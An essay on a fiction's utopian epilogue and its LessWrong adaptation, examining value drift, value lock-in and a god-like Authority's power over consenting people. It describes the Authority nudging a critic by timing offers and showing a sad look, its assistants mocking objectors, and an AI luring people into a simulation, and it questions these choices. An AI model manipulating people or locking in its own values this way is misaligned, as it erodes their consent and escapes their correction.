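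Copying can settle some love triangles. Juniper is married to Amaryllis, while his duplicate, called the Narrator, lives with Fenn. Fenn also has a duplicate, and the two Fenns share the Narrator. This works because all of them are happy with it. But a copy of Grak that kept his values would presumably also refuse to go home.

The remaining options are to change what people want, which needs their consent, or to give them a substitute. If Grak allowed it, a 'spian of Grak could move into Darili Irid and be a model son. But if Grak's father asked whether it was really Grak, it would have to tell him the truth.

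The private worlds would get around that, because nobody would know to ask. If all anyone wants is the experience of a loving son, every wish can come true at once and the theorem is false. It holds only if people's wishes are about the actual people in their lives. The Authority therefore relies on much the same assumption when it rejects the private worlds and when it concludes that utopia is impossible.

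### Raven and her 'spian Uther

Raven's situation is a harder version of the same problem. She wanted Uther to love her and stay on Aerb, but he never thought of her that way and wanted to leave. After the ending, she gets a 'spian of him and lives with it for months.

The 'spian doesn't have all of Uther's memories, because that would need his informed consent. The Authority has built it from Raven's memories of him and from public records. It also differs from the real man in ways that suit her. It treats her with admiration and respect, and it has no wish to go anywhere.

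Juniper hears about this mostly through gossip, and he hates it. He tells himself that he has no general objection to 'spians, but it still bothers him that this one expresses love perfectly without feeling any. If Raven told it to hate her, it would start at once. Amaryllis reminds him that he invented 'spians, and that he had argued it doesn't matter whether something is real so long as it is real to you. She is right that he is being inconsistent. The Authority is inconsistent too, since there would have been little reason to reject the private worlds if that argument were the whole truth.

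Juniper's disapproval is itself a wish about how somebody else lives, and he has no power to enforce it in the heavens. In Fenn's game, he names "Other people" as the least awesome thing about heaven.

He finally asks Raven about it in the back of a van in South Dakota, on a road trip that Fenn insisted on. He has misunderstood what the 'spian is for. Raven had her assistant build in points of conflict, places where she would see through the act or feel that something was off. Three months ago she also asked for a change to her own responses, so that the good moments with him would wear off faster. She is getting bored, and it hurts her to admit it. She expects to leave him eventually, and accepts that the year has been an extended version of the goodbye she never had on the Long Stairs.

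This is a better use of a 'spian than Juniper feared. Only Uther could have given Raven what she wanted, but the 'spian can help her stop wanting it. It has taken a year of living with an imitation, though, and even after Raven explains, Juniper wonders whether this is a healthy way to go about it.

She is not quite finished with Uther either. She has asked to meet the Aerb version of Arthur, a real sixteen-year-old who is neither Uther nor the boy Juniper knew in Kansas. He refused twice before agreeing. The assistants have approved the meeting, and although Juniper thinks it is a bad idea, he can only tell her so.

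## Does the utopia lock in one person's values, and what do readers say?

Juniper could also edit his own feelings about Raven's choices. In the back of the van, he promises to spend another week trying to get over his discomfort, and says that if he can't, he will "just do an edit". Amaryllis has already told him there would be nothing wrong with that. Anyone in the heavens can rewrite their own feelings, which complicates the question of whether Juniper has imposed his values on everyone.

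### Soul magic and value drift

On Aerb, people needed soul magic for this. In chapter 78, "The Sacrifice", Juniper asks Grak what would raise his loyalty score, because one more point would give Juniper quick access to Grak's soul. Grak replies that Juniper has only ever made an effort with him to get something. Juniper tells him to fuck off. Grak then points out that he did once confide in Juniper, who treated it as unimportant.

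Juniper doesn't want to think about this while he is "this socially inept", so he goes into his own soul and moves points from his mental scores to his insight. He can then see Grak's side, and he admits that he failed him. Grak's loyalty immediately rises to ten.

Juniper only moved ability points, but he came out with a different view of what he owed a friend. The edit seems to have done some good, since he was wrong and more insight helped him notice. But he chose what sort of person would think about the question before he thought about it. He also got the reward Grak had just accused him of chasing.

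Editing values directly is riskier. Suppose an edit would change someone's values from *V* to *W*. He judges it by *V* beforehand and may refuse, but if he accepts, he will then judge it by *W* and probably be glad he did it. Through a series of edits, each small enough for him to accept, he can end up far from *V* without regretting any of them. This is usually called value drift.

Juniper has some protection against this on Aerb. He checks his character sheet for afflictions after an edit. Before he gives up four skills for temporary mastery of soul magic, his friends go over a paper copy of the sheet with him and help choose which ones. He hates this, but says you can't maintain a democracy if you defect whenever a vote goes against you. An edit could also damage the means of undoing it. He once drained his skill in soul magic to zero, and it took him a few hours to get it back.

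The Second Empire had no such protection for the people it governed. Those who could change other people's traits and values also decided which ones were good for them. Uther erased all knowledge of a related magic, called spirit, from Aerb because he feared what would happen if it spread. Juniper does roughly the opposite when he becomes a god, letting everyone edit themselves but forbidding them to edit anyone else without consent.

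### Editing yourself in heaven

Amaryllis starts her first morning in heaven with bacon. She used to enjoy each bite slightly less than the one before, but she has now given herself a bottomless stomach and made every bite as good as the first, provided the cooking is the same.

A simple model shows how much this changes. If the first slice gives pleasure *a*, and each later slice gives a fraction *r* of the pleasure of the one before, then *n* slices give

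*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … + *ar*ⁿ⁻¹.

With *r* = 0.9, Amaryllis's total pleasure would stay below 10*a* however much she ate. She has set *r* to 1, so the total is *na*, which grows without limit. An agent that cared only about this pleasure would never stop eating. Amaryllis finishes her breakfast and talks to her husband, so something else she values must make her stop. The edit is harmless as long as she leaves the rest of her values alone.

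By the time of the road trip she has gone much further, stripping out almost all her bodily functions, and some days she doesn't wear a body. She argues that anyone who keeps sneezing for the fun of it ought to make sneezing more fun, and that people who don't are just attached to the way things are. Valencia likes being interrupted by her body because she thinks it helps with mindfulness. Grak turned off nightmares after dreaming that he was still a warder. Fenn begs them to drop the subject, because "traditionalist versus modifiers" is now politics.

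Raven objects to the whole arrangement. She tells Juniper that he didn't live through the Second Empire as she did, and that she isn't comfortable giving people such power over themselves, "even with failsafes, even with guidance". In the same conversation, she admits to having changed how quickly she tires of her 'spian Uther. This is a little awkward, but she can make one cautious edit to help herself give something up and still think that a whole population will eventually do something foolish.

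This is also a problem without coercion. The avatar who offers to help the farmer with his sadness calls such feelings "unpleasant and unnecessary emotions". If the farmer accepts, he will be happier, and one fewer person will be unhappy with the new order. Juniper proposes to treat his own doubts about Raven in the same way. Requiring consent stops others from removing people's objections, but people can still remove their own, and then nobody is left to raise them.

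### How Juniper became the Authority

While planning the heavens, Juniper consulted "avatars of my party members" as well as the people he had unfrozen. Since avatars are parts of the Authority, he may partly have been consulting his own model of his friends.

The Juniper who split off to live with his friends kept a few godly memories he thought were important. He describes the Authority, who has had several thousand subjective years of reflection and study, as a heightened version of himself, "smarter, wiser, with all the Juniper bumps removed".

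Thousands of years of reflection ought to have improved him. The teenager who told Tiff that her grief was nothing compared to his would have made a dreadful god. But he had to decide which of his own traits were faults, and nobody had the power to overrule him. If he mistook a fault for a virtue and kept it, all that reflection might only have given him better arguments for it.

He seems to have kept little privilege for the Juniper who lives in heaven, who has to petition like everyone else when he wants somebody resurrected. Valencia does complain that he and Fenn got their duplicates without asking, though she is mostly teasing him.

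### The case for lock-in

Value lock-in means that one set of values controls the future and can no longer be changed. The Authority certainly has control. It will lend people power on request, within limits it sets, but an avatar says a power dynamic "will always exist between us".

It is harder to say whether the Authority's values can change. The same avatar says that people may argue against the Authority in any heaven, that it will listen, and that "perhaps, we will change our mind". Since the Authority never lies, this is presumably sincere. Still, it has to judge every petition by its current values. A petition can succeed by showing that it has applied those values badly, but anyone who wants it to adopt different values has to persuade it using the current ones.

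Its few unbreakable commitments cannot be changed even that way. It also has to approve nearly every birth, so it has a lot of influence over who will be alive to consent to its rule in a thousand years.

The epilogue shows a child growing up under this rule. Valencia's daughter, also called Juniper, reads a book about the old days and asks why people wanted to be hurt. She apparently can't imagine that anyone could be hurt without agreeing to it. When she asks why god did that, her mother says it was a time before god, which leaves out the Dungeon Master. The girl is afraid that god might disappear. Valencia says she knows him personally and that he will watch over them forever.

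### The case against it

The Authority's values leave people many choices, including where to live, whether to let it read their minds and how much of their own nature to keep. A traditionalist and someone who no longer has a body can both live as they like, and neither can force the other to change. Those values mostly concern how people may treat each other, whereas the Second Empire had a view about what people should be like.

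This difference makes lock-in much less frightening, but it doesn't make the system neutral. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer can have a 'spian to hurt, but can't have justice as he understands it. Someone who thinks nobody should have absolute power can move to a low heaven where the Authority supplies nothing, but the Authority will still decide whether he may stay. The ending locks in Juniper's values about how to govern, as revised by the god he became, and leaves most other values to the people living there.

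### Mercen's challenge

Mercen Honth, a lecturer whose students vanish from his classroom, makes the story's best argument against the Authority. He calls the disappearance a show of force. He says power coerces people even when nobody uses it, "because the threat of use hangs over the conversation".

The political philosopher Philip Pettit makes a similar point about what he calls domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On this view, the Authority's good behavior isn't enough, because everyone's freedom depends on that behavior continuing.

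The avatar replies that an imbalance of power was unavoidable and that it was better to be open about it. This is partly fair, because a god can't talk to Mercen, a lecturer, as an equal. But the Authority can limit what it might do to him, and it does so through binding commitments, such as not lying to him. These commitments make the new order hard to change, but they are also his main protection against it.

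The conversation shows how much influence the Authority has without making threats. The avatar offers to heal Mercen's bad leg, and he refuses. She offers again after telling him that many of his students have already left for the heavens. He notices that she is asking now because she expects him to accept. She confirms this, and he accepts. He was free to refuse both times, but she chose when to ask. When he turns down a way of hiding his feelings from her, she briefly looks sad, although the Authority has promised never to feel any emotion. Her sad look is a form of persuasion, even if it perhaps doesn't count as a lie.

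The Authority adapts its manner to each listener. About two hours after the world ends, a woman on a beach asks her assistant, whom she has named Trish, how anybody could hate all this. Trish says that "people suck butts" and sorts the objectors into those obsessed with what is real and those who hate change. The answer is a friendly joke, but every assistant is part of the Authority, so the woman is hearing the Authority's own description of its critics.

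Mercen also suspects that it won't take his complaints seriously, because it can predict them. The avatar recommends the middle heavens, where he could find good company and write petitions against the Authority. This reminds him of the Crimson Empire, presumably the adaptation's name for the Second Empire, which allowed protest only in authorised forms. By the end he has agreed to stay only in case his students come back, and he doesn't want to be there any longer than he has to.

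### The LessWrong adaptation

The LessWrong adaptation of the epilogue has six chapters, with some details changed to avoid spoilers. The adapter once considered turning the first chapter into a reading for an introductory course on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

The adapter says they posted the adaptation because people who hope to use superintelligent AI to bring about a utopia should think about what it would be like and where it would fall short. They especially like the idea that flaws would remain even with unlimited power, and that some people would prefer the old world. When a commenter was surprised that anyone would pick this as a favourite utopia, the adapter replied that it was a favourite depiction because it explores the downsides, but not necessarily a favourite outcome. Wales gave permission for the adaptation, but we can't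 tell from that whether he would want to live in the heavens himself.

Several commenters would accept this utopia. One found parts of it disconcerting but would be very happy with it, given that the likely alternative was annihilation. Another said it was the closest anyone could get to giving people what they want, and regretted only that there would be nobody left to help.

The most hostile commenter wrote that "power is happening to you". On this reading, the Authority talks about consent but intends to keep its power and have people say yes to it. The commenter compared the story to *Friendship is Optimal*, a fan fiction in which an AI persuades people to move into a simulated world of ponies, and called it the same dystopia without the ponies. When somebody asked what would be better once a superintelligence exists, the answer was "I want to be the superintelligence", which is honest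 but doesn't help anybody else. Another reader replied that power had been happening to them all their life, and that what matters is whether that power is moral and trustworthy.

That reply is right that nobody consents to the society they are born into. But people can hope to outlast a bad ordinary government, because it has rivals and its rulers die, whereas they can't outlast the Authority.

Readers may also judge the Authority harshly because it took charge of everything. A listener to HPMOR Podcast, discussing Valencia's troubles in chapters 113 to 116, suggested the name "Good Samaritan's Curse" for this pattern, in which someone who steps in and improves the odds is blamed when the task fails anyway. The Authority ended nearly all suffering, and readers hold it responsible for the rest. This is less unfair to a god than to Valencia, since nobody but the god can step in.

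### Stakes that people can take back

Another commenter called the story horror and objected that "a stake you can revoke was never staked". On this view, a dangerous life in the lowest heavens is a kind of pretence if people can withdraw their consent to pain at any moment.

This is too strong as a general rule. Married people can divorce, but they have still staked something on the marriage. Someone who leaves one of the lowest heavens can lose a home and all their neighbours. It is more convincing about the worst dangers, because a mountaineer who can leave the mountain halfway through a fall isn't taking the risk mountaineers take now.

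One reply suggested asking the Authority to read your mind and tell you whether you would ever back out. The first commenter answered that this had stripped away the illusion of free will, and greeted the replier as a "fellow one boxer". In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a one-boxer accepts that a predictor already knows what they will choose. The mind reading would show whose commitment is sincere, but people could still back out. Another reader didn't mind losing the stakes, because they found it exhausting that so much of life is gambling.

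### The trillionth year

A more sympathetic reader pointed out that the story stops too early. The hard part of a utopia is making someone's trillionth year worthwhile, but the epilogue doesn't reach anyone's hundredth. People seem to be moving up to the high heavens very quickly, so the lower ones may be temporary. The story barely shows what life at the top is like.

The arithmetic supports this worry if people only move up. Suppose one per cent of the people in the lower heavens leave each year. The share still there after *t* years is 0.99ᵗ, or about 37 per cent after a century and 0.004 per cent after a thousand years. But if one in a thousand of the people at the top also comes back down each year, the lower heavens settle at about nine per cent of the population. These rates are invented, but any steady return stops the lower heavens from emptying.

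People are free to go back down, but they may not want to. Someone who moves up may become cleverer and edit their tastes, and the edited person then decides whether to return. This is value drift again, on the scale of a whole society. Valencia is a mildly reassuring example, because she lives in the high heavens and still worries about her children and likes burgers.

Boredom is the other long-run problem. One commenter imagined having an orgy with a hundred 'spians, learning everything, then speeding up time to wait for something that never happens. Grak predicts that within twenty years people will seek out weirdness for its own sake. Juniper replies that people can remove their need for novelty, or make every rereading of a book feel like the first. The last chapter of the adaptation has "deep dives", simulations that people enter with edited memories. The reader who raised the trillionth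 year found these appealing, but took them as an admission that utopia isn't enough unless people can forget they are in it.

A different commenter would restrict such changes from the start. This person's "vague intuition" was that a superintelligence should make people happy while keeping their experiences close to those of our ancestors. In mathematical terms, it would choose a distribution of experiences *P* to maximise

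E[*h*] − *β* × KL(*P* ‖ *A*).

Here E[*h*] is average happiness under *P*, *A* is the ancestral distribution of experiences, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The number *β* sets how heavily departures are penalized. The best *P* gives each experience *x* a weight proportional to *A*(*x*) × exp(*h*(*x*)/*β*), so happy experiences become more common and miserable ones rarer.

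An experience our ancestors never had gets zero weight. This rules out Amaryllis's bacon and most of the drift. But every horror our ancestors did experience keeps some weight unless the designer excludes it separately. The rule also makes the past the standard for everyone, which would be a much tighter lock-in than Juniper's.

### Galaxies and followers

One commenter thought competition would return under a superintelligent AI in our universe because, unlike the Authority, it couldn't make more land on request. Millions of people might each ask for millions of galaxies. If a million people each asked for a million galaxies, they would want a trillion in total, roughly the number thought to exist in the observable universe.

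The AI would then need a rule for sharing. It could give everyone the same amount, or it could give more to the people who would get more out of it. If people can edit their own desires, the second rule gives them a reason to make themselves greedier, because whoever wants galaxies most will receive the most. The commenter would count only "authentic" preferences, but then the AI has to decide which of people's desires are really theirs, a decision the Authority never had to make about land.

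Status would be scarce as well. People might edit themselves to be irresistibly charismatic, so the AI would need rules about when charm amounts to hacking someone's mind. The commenter also imagined one person editing himself to be subservient to another in return for some of the other's resources. Both would have consented, and the subservient one would probably say afterwards that he was glad he did it.
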